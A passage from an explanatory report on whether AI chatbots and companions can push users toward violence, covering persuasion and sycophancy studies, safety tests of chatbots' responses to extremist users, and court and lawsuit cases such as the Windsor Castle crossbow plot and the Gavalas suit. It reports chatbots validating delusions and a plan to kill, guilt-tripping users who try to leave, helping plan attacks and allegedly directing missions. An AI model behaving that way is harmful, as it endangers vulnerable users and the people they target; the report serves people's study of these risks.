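The donation result also can't be predicted from the opinion results. Several of the same researchers had already found sizeable effects on political acts, such as signing petitions, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). The effects on opinion and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best were less effective at getting people to act. Ranking chatbots by how well they win arguments could therefore be a poor guide to how well they get people to act.

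### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the experiment closest to a handler's slow persuasion, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

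Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force users to sit through an argument.

This result is directly relevant to the fear that a companion could change someone's views over months without his noticing. Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen topic, but here the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. A companion with a hidden agenda would face the same problem, since most of its users' conversations would be about something else. Even Carrick mostly wanted to talk about things other than Islamic State. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI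 persuasion?* that the strong effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

But the experiment tested only part of what handlers do. Hussain befriended Cromitie and then asked him openly, more than once. In the experiment, everyone who had the open conversation had first spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot. Without a group that skipped those eight weeks, we can't tell whether familiarity made people easier to persuade, which is what we most want to know about handlers.

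The study also did not test the effects of attachment or isolation. The researchers assigned people to a chatbot at random, so the results describe an average participant, not a lonely person who chose a companion and came to depend on it. The chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas a companion that encourages a grievance reinforces an existing belief. Persuading someone about an economic policy also differs from persuading them to accept a plan to hurt someone.

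Finally, an average can hide a rare but large effect. A shift of 1 percentage point means that, on balance, about one person in a hundred changed sides. That is a small effect in an election, but it would be catastrophic if an AI companion had the same effect on its users' willingness to attack someone. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a companion would have this effect.

### Attachment and dependence

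Researchers have studied attachment to chatbots separately from persuasion. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and whether people discussed personal matters. Those who used the chatbot more each day reported feeling lonelier, depending on it more emotionally, and spending less time with other people.

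But the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to a companion made people feel less lonely over a week. Both findings could be true if a companion relieves loneliness in the short term but gradually replaces other company. A handler would most easily influence someone whose companion comforts him and who has nobody else.

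De Freitas also led *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of what happens when a user says goodbye. Popular companion apps answered more than a third of the farewells in the sample by trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or using similar tactics. In experiments with American adults, replies like these increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, seemed to keep people chatting.

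So being able to close the app does not fully protect a user from pressure, although sending a few more messages is a very small concession.

None of these studies tested whether users attached to an AI persona are easier to persuade to harm someone. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the participants and cite evidence that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI that someone has confided in for a year may have some of that advantage, but this is still a guess.

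### Sycophancy and memory

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with users to please them, even when they are wrong. This can happen without anyone designing it, because developers reward the replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. ISD cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot was ten times more likely to respond to users affirmatively than critically. OpenAI withdrew one version of its GPT-4o model after concerns that its excessive agreeableness was validating negative emotions and harmful beliefs.

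Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot was less agreeable. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better. The researchers measured opinions and stated intentions, and did not check whether participants later repaired their relationships.

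This seems to conflict with the finding that AI can't strengthen political attitudes. The most likely explanation is that the topics differ. People know that others disagree about housing policy, but when they describe a quarrel with a colleague, they tell the chatbot only their side, and its agreement may feel like an independent verdict. If this explanation is right, sycophancy is more dangerous for someone who feels wronged by particular people than for someone with extreme political opinions.

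Unlike a handler, a sycophantic chatbot mostly follows the user instead of trying to lead them somewhere. When Cromitie held back, Hussain kept pushing, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would probably have agreed with Cromitie. Sycophancy should therefore affect people who already lean towards violence much more than those who are reluctant.

Memory can make the agreement accumulate. A language model generates each reply from text that includes the conversation so far. If one reply affirms that a user's boss is persecuting him, that claim becomes part of the input for the next reply. Many companions also save notes about the user and add them to later conversations, so the claim can reappear weeks later as an established fact. A human friend might remember the claim too, but might also have met the boss and so have other evidence for judging it.

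### How chatbots answer extremist users

ISD measured the outputs of ten chatbots. Its analysts posed as users in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Some of these imaginary users were only curious, some already held extremist views, and some wanted to act on them. Each conversation had ten prompts, and the test produced 1,800 responses in all. The analysts scored each response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

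| Chatbot | Type | Average risk score | High-risk responses (4 or above), out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya, from the platform Gab | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
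| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, is an outlier. It often added extremist claims that the user had not asked for. The other nine chatbots, which ISD calls mainstream, gave 54 high-risk responses out of 1,620, or one in 30. More than half of their responses challenged the user or tried to steer him away from harm.

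The three companions averaged 2.0 and the six mainstream general-purpose chatbots 1.5. Companions gave 33 of the 54 high-risk responses, but 22 of those came from Nomi, and Replika and Character.AI each gave fewer than the general-purpose Gemini. The test conditions were also not fully equivalent, because ISD set up the companions as friends with traits such as "edgy", "loyal" and "judgement-free" and does not describe giving the general-purpose chatbots a similar character. Part of the difference may therefore come from the personas rather than the products, and anyone who sets up a companion can choose its persona.

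Risk also rose during conversations, from an average of 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, together about half of the average increase, while Claude's did not change. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim at the start but had adopted it by the end. ISD suggests that early caution may weaken as a conversation gets longer, or that the models are aligning themselves with the user. Another possible explanation is that later prompts were more demanding, because the analysts were instructed to depart from the script and probe further wherever a chatbot gave a harmful or inconsistent answer.

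The chatbots did not become more careful as the imaginary user moved closer to action. The average mainstream score was 1.8 for curious users, 1.6 for committed extremists and 1.7 for those who wanted to act.

Even so, ISD reports that none of the ten chatbots suggested or encouraged violence, and that all of them, including Arya, almost always pushed back against it. The most common harm was validating or introducing a conspiracy theory, which occurred in 121 of the 216 high-risk responses, but most of those came from Arya. Among the mainstream chatbots, conspiracy theories appeared 17 times, as did encouragement to take political action, such as protesting. Nine responses from mainstream chatbots treated violence vaguely or uncritically, all in conversations with users who wanted to act.

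In the 3N model's terms, these chatbots sometimes supplied the narrative but did not tell anyone to attack. They were also tested over only ten prompts, while Carrick's officer wrote to him on 55 days. Nobody has published a comparable test of a companion that remembers its user for months.

### Chatbots that help with an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN instead tested whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots, including the companions Character.AI and Replika. Eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously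 Helpful* reports that DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

These results also describe outputs, and they mostly concern ability rather than motive, since the imaginary boy had already shown an interest in violence. Gizmodo found them alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

Chatbots encouraged violence less often than they helped with it. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, out of more than 700 responses from all ten chatbots. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, that would be about one in ten of Character.AI's. ISD found no encouragement of violence from Character.AI in its 180 responses. The two groups used different prompts and characters, and Character.AI offers many characters, so the results of one test may poorly predict those of another.

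The most extreme output comes from one researcher's test. Ciriello's *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (2025) describes how he created a character on Nomi and set it to an explicit role-playing mode. In under 90 minutes, the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. When he said he wanted to take others with him, it enthusiastically supported the idea and suggested ways to do more harm.

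Nomi's developers replied that anyone can manipulate a language model into harmful output, and that Ciriello must have done so in bad faith. They also complained that they had not received the evidence they asked for. The Conversation, which published his article, said it had sent them a detailed summary but no full transcript, partly to limit legal liability. The developers' objection is reasonable for typical use, since Ciriello set out to provoke the chatbot and chose the settings himself. But a third party who wanted a dangerous persona could choose the same settings. His test shows that a companion chatbot on the market could explicitly encourage a user to kill, but not how often it would do so for an ordinary user, or whether anyone would act on it.

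### Why no experiment measures violence

To measure a chatbot's effect on violence directly, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that encourages violence and then count attacks. Participants could consent to the risk to themselves but not on behalf of their victims. If the researchers stepped in before every attack, they could not measure the chatbot's effect on the number of attacks.

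The numbers are also prohibitive. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would attack somebody during the study, and that the chatbot doubles this risk. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

The chatbot would then have caused about 24 additional attacks. A smaller study would harm fewer people but would probably not detect the effect. With 3,160 participants, as in the eight-week experiment, there would most likely be no attacks, even if all of them used the chatbot that doubled the risk.

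## Violent incidents in which a chatbot took part

Since nobody can run that experiment, the only direct evidence about chatbots and violence comes from attacks that people have attempted or carried out. For each one, we need to know what the person intended and had prepared before the chatbot became involved, what the chatbot added, and how much of this has been proved. The best-documented case is the 2021 break-in at Windsor Castle, where the attacker pleaded guilty and a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence. For most of the others, the main source is a lawsuit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote.

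The cases also differ in what the chatbot did:

- **Planning aid:** it gave information or a plan to someone who had already decided to attack.
- **Validation:** it endorsed a belief or an intention that the user brought to it, such as a fear that a relative was a spy.
- **Active direction:** it proposed the act and told the user where to go or what to do.

One conversation can include all of these. The distinction matters because someone who asks a chatbot for help with his own plan might well have acted without it, while someone who follows a chatbot's instructions might never have thought of the act.

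### Windsor Castle

Shortly after 8 a.m. on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer saw Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. Chail told the officer that he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the crossbow when ordered to. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Hilliard (2023) examined the year before the offences in detail to decide how far mental illness had reduced Chail's responsibility.

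Chail made his plan in early 2021. He said he wanted to give his life a purpose and avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of Indian civilians. He applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family, but neither application led to a job. Over the following months he looked for a gun on the dark web, searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" and, on 9 November, bought a crossbow. He joined the companion app Replika on 2 December, just over three weeks before the break-in, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea, the intended victim or the weapon.

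Chail created a companion called Sarai on Replika. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages and chatted almost every night from 8 to 22 December. When Chail asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it answered "Absolutely I do". On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai called this "very wise" and, when he asked why, said it knew he was very well trained. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

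In the exchanges that Hilliard describes, the same companion also objected to Chail's death, but not to his plan to kill the Queen. On 11 December Chail said he would probably die after achieving his purpose. The companion replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, when he said he would die the next day, it said it would never let that happen, but then agreed that they would be united in death. An affectionate character that mostly agrees with its user might well respond this way, because it can support whatever the user wants to do and still plead with them not to die.

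In a police interview two months later, Chail said he had changed his mind while hiding in the castle grounds. He said he had remembered "what the woman said", that his purpose was to live, and had realised he wasn't a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. There is some reason to doubt this account. At 08:06, about four minutes before he surrendered, Chail sent some thirty people a video announcing the assassination, with a message that his death was near. He also said he had walked up to the police, although the officer had already seen him and begun to approach. But when interviewers suggested that he had surrendered because the plan was failing, he denied it and repeated his explanation.

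If he was telling the truth, the chatbot may have made him more likely to enter the castle grounds but less likely to shoot. Its handler effect could then have opposite signs for the two acts.

### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

Since childhood, Chail had seen or heard three men and a woman, whom he sometimes called angels. He came to believe that the woman and Sarai were the same person. The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether he had lost touch with reality.

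Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, interviewed Chail for four hours and concluded that he was not psychotic. He thought Chail recognised the four figures as imaginary, could control them, and used them to feel less lonely. In his view, Chail was an isolated, naive young man who wanted purpose and notoriety and understood that Sarai was software. On 18 December, for example, Chail had asked whether it loved him only because of its programming.

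Dr Hafferty, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, for most of 2022, thought he had become progressively psychotic. In his view, Chail had turned his rejections by the military, his sense of failure and his wish to die into a story about killing the monarch. He saw Chail's relationship with the chatbot, Sarai, as part of the same decline. Chail later said for several months that Sarai was real. Dr Brown, who took over his care, also diagnosed psychosis, but thought it had only partly impaired his ability to make rational choices. He added that someone so lonely, depressed and suicidal would have been particularly vulnerable to a chatbot's encouragement.

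Blackwood agreed with Brown that the encouragement might have mattered, and thought the supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions. In Hilliard's account of their evidence, none of the psychiatrists traced the plan itself to the chatbot. But their disagreement affects how much its words could have influenced him. If Chail thought an angel was speaking through the app, "very wise" was closer to a religious endorsement than to flattery from a program, and "Your purpose is to live" would also have had more authority.

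Hilliard decided that both sides were partly right. He was sure that Chail was not psychotic when he applied for the police and military jobs, and found that mental illness had not produced the idea of killing the Queen. Chail then became psychotic gradually, beginning no earlier than September, and his delusions built on ideas he already had. By Christmas he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Hilliard also accepted, against Blackwood's opinion, that Chail was autistic. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, and ordered that he stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed.

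Hilliard did not estimate how much the chatbot had added, and Chail's own statements are mixed. In an email he tried to send his sister on the night of the break-in, he doubted that much could have stopped him. He later speculated to Brown that he wouldn't have committed the offence if the Ministry of Defence Police had hired him. He also told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been quite a big motivation. Without Replika, he might have attached the same hope to the woman he already imagined, though he had presumably never received thousands of messages from her, as he did from the chatbot.

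The app probably added little to the chance that he would try something, but it probably did more to strengthen his resolve in the last three weeks. Many people who approve of violence, and some who plan it, never go through with it, so encouragement at that stage could still have made a difference. Replika had not responded to the BBC's requests for comment when the BBC published its account.

### The killing in Greenwich

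Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. CBS News reported that officials ruled the deaths a homicide and a suicide.

Soelberg had spent months telling ChatGPT that he was under surveillance and that people were trying to kill him. Carrier Management (2025) reports a claim that these conversations convinced him he had made the chatbot conscious and had a "divine instrument system" in his neck and brain. According to the complaint quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case*, ChatGPT "validated and magnified each new paranoid belief" and portrayed the people closest to him, especially his mother, as adversaries.

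The estates of Adams and her son, Soelberg, have both sued OpenAI, but they describe ChatGPT's influence differently. Adams's estate, which also sued OpenAI's partner Microsoft, says that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued about two and a half weeks later. Its lawyers argue in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that the chatbot "encouraged and convinced" him to murder her. This comes close to saying that the chatbot directed the killing, whereas Adams's estate claims that it validated his delusions. The stronger claim also suits Soelberg's estate better, because it moves more of the blame from him to the company. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

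How much the chatbot influenced him depends largely on when his fears began, which the two estates' publicised claims don't make clear. If he thought his mother was plotting against him before the conversations, the chatbot may have agreed with a belief that was already dangerous. If he began with a vague fear of surveillance and the conversations turned it towards her, they may have supplied the most important part of his motive.

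A chatbot could make someone more dangerous without mentioning violence. A man who thinks his mother is trying to kill him may see attacking her as self-defence. A safety test that looks only for replies endorsing violence would miss a conversation in which the chatbot just agreed that she was a threat.

### Gavalas and the truck

The lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas makes the strongest claim that a chatbot actively directed a user. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. He had separated from his wife and had no documented history of mental illness. He first used Google's chatbot Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). In August 2025 he began using its voice feature, and on one day he and the chatbot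 exchanged more than 1,000 messages, as NDTV reported from an analysis of the logs. He died by suicide in early October.

Jargon (2026) reviewed transcripts of the chats for the Wall Street Journal article *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, which generally separates the transcripts' contents from the lawsuit's claims. In the transcripts, Gemini expressed sympathy for Gavalas about his marriage, discussed whether AI could be sentient, and later described his approaching death as the end of "Jonathan Gavalas, the man". It also reminded him several times that it was a language model taking part in a fictional role-play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time.

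According to the lawsuit, Gemini sent Gavalas on missions to obtain a robot body so that they could be together. One took him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that the plan was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. Gavalas told the chatbot that he had gone there armed with knives and that no truck came. On 1 October the chatbot gave him a door code and sent him back for a medical mannequin. The code didn't work, so the chatbot told him to withdraw.

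If this account is accurate, the chatbot did much of what human handlers do. It gave Gavalas a cause and a place to go, suggested that federal agents were watching him, and told him not to trust his father. It could also use real addresses. Jay Edelson, the father's lawyer, argues that finding the place made Gavalas believe the story more, whereas an address with no building might have shown him that it was invented.

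Nothing on record suggests that Gavalas planned violence before these conversations, and without them he would have had no reason to wait for a truck near an airport, so the handler effect on the trip could be very large. The effect on violence is harder to judge. The headline on O'Brien's article describes Gavalas as having resisted the call for a mass-casualty event, but in both the article and the lawsuit the truck never appears, so nobody knows what he would have done to a driver. The public evidence for the armed trip is also mostly what he told the chatbot, which may be unreliable. Carrick, for example, may have invented exploits to impress his online friends.

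Google's main reply is that the chats were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to a spokesperson quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* adds that Gemini identified itself as AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The lawsuit says Gemini activated no safety tools and made no such referral. The evidence favours Google on this point, since Jargon found a couple of referrals in the final conversation alone and NDTV reports at least twelve attempts to intervene.

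The role-play defence is weaker. Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into the story, and Gemini often followed, so some of the direction probably came from him. But role-play is no longer only fiction once a participant acts on it, and a hotline number does little if the next message resumes the story. On his last day, hours before its final referrals, Gemini wrote "Just you and me, and the finish line".

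### The North Carolina poisoning

In November 2026 James Gates, a North Carolina man, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he survived an alleged poisoning the year before and accuses ChatGPT of helping his estranged wife plan it. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he says the chatbot fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. It then allegedly wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

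In this case, the chatbot would have offered validation and then help with planning. A chatbot that did both would be more dangerous than one that did either alone, because the user could get confirmation and a method without looking elsewhere. But if Gates's wife had decided to kill him before she opened the app, the chatbot contributed only the plan.

So far this is one side's account of a broken marriage. The claim that her fears were delusions comes from the man she feared, and no court has tested it yet. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that he called ChatGPT an "echo chamber" and that OpenAI replied that it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police. The ban suggests that OpenAI found a violation of its rules, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot or the user first raised the idea of murder.

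### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and died of an apparently self-inflicted wound.

OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months earlier, for what it called "furtherance of violent activities". *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the conversations contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege an internal safety team recommended giving the logs to the police and company leaders vetoed it. After OpenAI closed the account, she opened another.

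The public record contains a lot about what she told ChatGPT but little about its replies. The plaintiffs accuse the company of "substantial assistance and encouragement", and Edelson, who represents them too, says that the chatbot was helping to plan murders. Without the replies, the best-supported description of its role is as a confidant. She disclosed violent ideas to it, as attackers have often disclosed them to friends or in diaries. The flagged account shows that she had such ideas by June 2025, but not whether she had them before she first used the chatbot.

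OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police, and Altman has apologised to the town for the company's failure to report the account. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making such decisions don't prioritise safety. He also denied the plaintiffs' claim that another executive, Chris Lehane, was involved in the original decision. British Columbia's government has also sued, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the government's suit, too, relies on the rejected recommendation. A failure to warn the police could have led to deaths even if the chatbot had no influence on Van Rootselaar.

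### Attackers who used a chatbot to prepare

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Livelsberger left notes that gave political and personal reasons for the act, and nothing the police released suggests that those reasons came from ChatGPT. It seems to have saved him some searching, which is a small effect if he could have found the same facts elsewhere.

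That May, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had reportedly used a chatbot to prepare the attack and write a manifesto. Help with a manifesto is less clearly a planning aid than facts about explosives are, because spending weeks putting a grievance into words may make someone more certain of it. But if his hatred predated his use of the chatbot, the case still fits planning aid better than direction.

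The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died, is harder to classify. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman suing OpenAI over the shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it, while the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence is mostly about what the company knew, so it doesn't settle what the chatbot wrote. If ChatGPT only answered practical questions, it was a planning aid, but if the plaintiff is right, it was also a source of validation.

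### How the cases compare

| Case | Before the chatbot | What the chatbot added | How well established | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle | Plan, intended victim and crossbow | Praise for the plan, reassurance about timing, and a plea to live | Guilty plea, messages shown in court, judge's findings | Validation |
| Greenwich | Unclear when his fears began | Agreement with his fears, allegedly including fears of his mother | Killing established; influence alleged | Validation |
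| Gavalas | No known violent intent | Missions, locations and imagined enemies | Journalists have seen transcripts; missions mostly alleged | Active direction |
| North Carolina | A failing marriage; intent unknown | Alleged confirmation of her fears, then a murder plan | Alleged by the husband | Validation and planning aid |
| Tumbler Ridge | Violent ideas by June 2025; earlier intent unknown | Somewhere to disclose them; encouragement alleged | Flagged account confirmed by OpenAI; replies mostly not public | Confidant |
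| Las Vegas | His own stated reasons | Technical information | Questions released by police | Planning aid |
| Pirkkala | Unclear | Reported help with preparation and a manifesto | Reported | Planning aid, provisionally |
| Florida State University | Unclear | Disputed | Encouragement alleged | Planning aid or validation |

The evidence is weakest where the claimed effects are largest. It is strongest in Chail's case, but he had formed his plan before he began talking to the chatbot. In Gavalas's case, the chatbot may have supplied the whole plan, but much of the evidence consists of allegations in his father's lawsuit.

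This is partly because of how evidence becomes public. Chail survived, so prosecutors collected his messages and psychiatrists examined him. Soelberg, Gavalas, Van Rootselaar and Livelsberger all died, so no criminal court will rule on what they intended. Their families and victims can sue the companies, but many civil cases settle before a judge makes any findings. It is also easier to prove that someone had a long-standing plan, which leaves traces such as a receipt for a crossbow, than to prove that they had none.

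### What a list of incidents cannot show

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the North Carolina case as the tenth homicide in less than two years that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting, although Gates survived. Ten cases don't necessarily show a pattern, because more than a billion people use chatbots, and some of them would commit murder even if chatbots didn't exist.

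If one chatbot user in 100,000 killed someone each year, which is well below the world's homicide rate, a billion users would include 10,000 killers a year, or 20,000 over two years, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have discussed their anger, their marriage or their weapons with a chatbot, because people now discuss almost everything with chatbots. If lawyers or reporters saw a connection to a chatbot in ten cases over those two years, that would be one in 2,000 of the killers.

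The same arithmetic means that a short list is not reassuring. If chatbots raised the number of killers among their users by 1 per cent, there would be about 100 more killers a year. Few of them might ever be listed, because police don't always search a suspect's chats and families don't always sue. The list could also look the same if chatbots lowered the number by 1 per cent, which would mean about 100 fewer killers a year.

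Counting lawsuits is even less informative, because most of those against OpenAI come from one shooting. Dupré reports that the company faces more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death. At least 37 of them concern the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with seven filed in April 2026 and thirty in September.

Chatbots also leave unusually good records. If an attacker's brother tells him over dinner that his boss deserves to suffer, nobody else may ever know, but if a chatbot writes the same thing, investigators can read the exact words and see when they were sent. The chatbot will therefore look more important in the case file, even if the brother had more influence. Gavalas's logs filled about 2,000 printed pages. A lawyer who searches that much text for damning passages will probably find some, and a defence lawyer who searches it for hotline numbers will find them too.

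Individual cases can still show what is possible. Chail's messages prove that, outside of research tests, a companion app on the market told an ordinary user that his plan to kill someone was wise. But to estimate how often such replies lead to violence, we would need to know how many other users stated a similar plan, what the chatbot told them, and what they did next. The companies have data on the first two. OpenAI, for example, could count the accounts it has closed for violent activity. One mass killing among twenty such accounts would make a closure an extremely strong warning sign, but one among 200,000 would make it a very weak one.

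### Attacks that never happened

Cases in which a chatbot talks someone out of an attack are almost certain to be missing from the record. A person who abandons a plan commits no offence that would lead the police to seize his phone and read the chats, and there is no victim to sue the company. He may also have good reasons not to tell anyone that he considered murder.

Such cases may be fairly common. Mainstream chatbots often pushed back in ISD's tests, and real users with violent thoughts presumably get many such replies. Some of these users were never going to attack anyone, so the reply changed nothing, but others may have been close to acting. A company could see from its logs that a user had stopped talking about an attack, but not whether he had changed his mind, had only been venting, or had moved to another app.

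We know about Chail's change of mind only because it came so late. When he remembered what Sarai had said, he was already inside the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow, and his messages became evidence. If those words had persuaded him on 11 December, when the companion first wrote them, he could have put the crossbow away, and nobody would have had a reason to look at his phone.

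## Which threat models the evidence supports

In the Windsor case, Chail was the only person who wanted anyone to die. Replika's makers were selling companionship, and he had created the character Sarai himself. In other cases, someone else would want the violence, and the user might not know it. Four threat models cover most of what researchers and officials fear.

| Threat model | Who intends violence | What the user is looking for |
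|---|---|---|
| **Drifting companion:** a commercial chatbot slides into approving of violence | Nobody at first | Company |
| **Echo persona:** a user builds a character that agrees with a plan he already has | The user | Approval |
| **Published persona:** an extremist group releases a character that incites people | The group | Answers, belonging or a joke |
| **Automated handlers:** a state or network runs many personas that seek out targets | The operator | Possibly nothing, since the persona finds him |

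### The drifting companion

In ISD's tests, companions became riskier as conversations went on, but none of them encouraged violence. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a worse result for one app, Ourdream AI, in September 2025. The researcher invented seven users, including an Islamist, an incel and an accelerationist (someone who wants to hasten society's collapse), and gave the companion a submissive, neutral or dominant personality. The researcher designed each conversation to climb five tiers, from a grievance to a stated intention to commit violence. The companion gained a point for each tier where it affirmed the user and lost one for each tier where it challenged him.

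The score reached 4 or 5, which the article counts as full escalation, in 28 per cent of cases. The companion pushed back early in 31 per cent. Dominant companions averaged 1.81 and submissive ones 0.43, but ideology made more difference than personality. Accelerationists averaged 3.33, while far-right users and incels averaged −0.78. The article attributes this to filters that catch notorious vocabulary but miss the same hostility in politer words. Some refusals also mocked the user as weak, which might confirm his belief that everyone despises him.

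According to the article, the app affirmed grievances from every ideology "without exception", which is hard to reconcile with those negative scores. A bigger limitation is that the invented users' prompts moved towards violence whatever the companion replied. The test therefore shows how often the app followed a user towards violence, but not whether it would have led one there. The article states that it did not measure any effect on behaviour.

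The evidence supports the claim that some AI companions on the market will approve of violence when a user brings it up. It gives much less support to the claim that a companion can lead a lonely person to carry out an attack. The Gavalas case is the strongest candidate for an example, but most of what is known about his missions comes from a lawsuit.

### The echo persona

In *You Talkin' to Me?*, the extremism researcher Kye Allen (2025) argues that a chatbot persona users create for themselves is a more likely near-term danger than a terrorist recruiting bot. He cites Matt Kriner, who runs an institute that studies digital extremism, as saying that would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine school shooters as chatbots and talked to them. But thousands of people have chatted with imitation murderers on Character.AI, and Allen sees no reason to think most of these users are dangerous.

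Chail fits this model best, because he had his plan and his crossbow before he created Sarai. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes two similar cases, both teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024 after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to Islamic State. Yeo judges that the chatbots amplified beliefs the teenagers already held. Allen mentions a third case, a 17-year-old in France accused of planning a jihadist attack. The teenager says that ChatGPT partly radicalised him, though a defendant has an obvious reason to say so.

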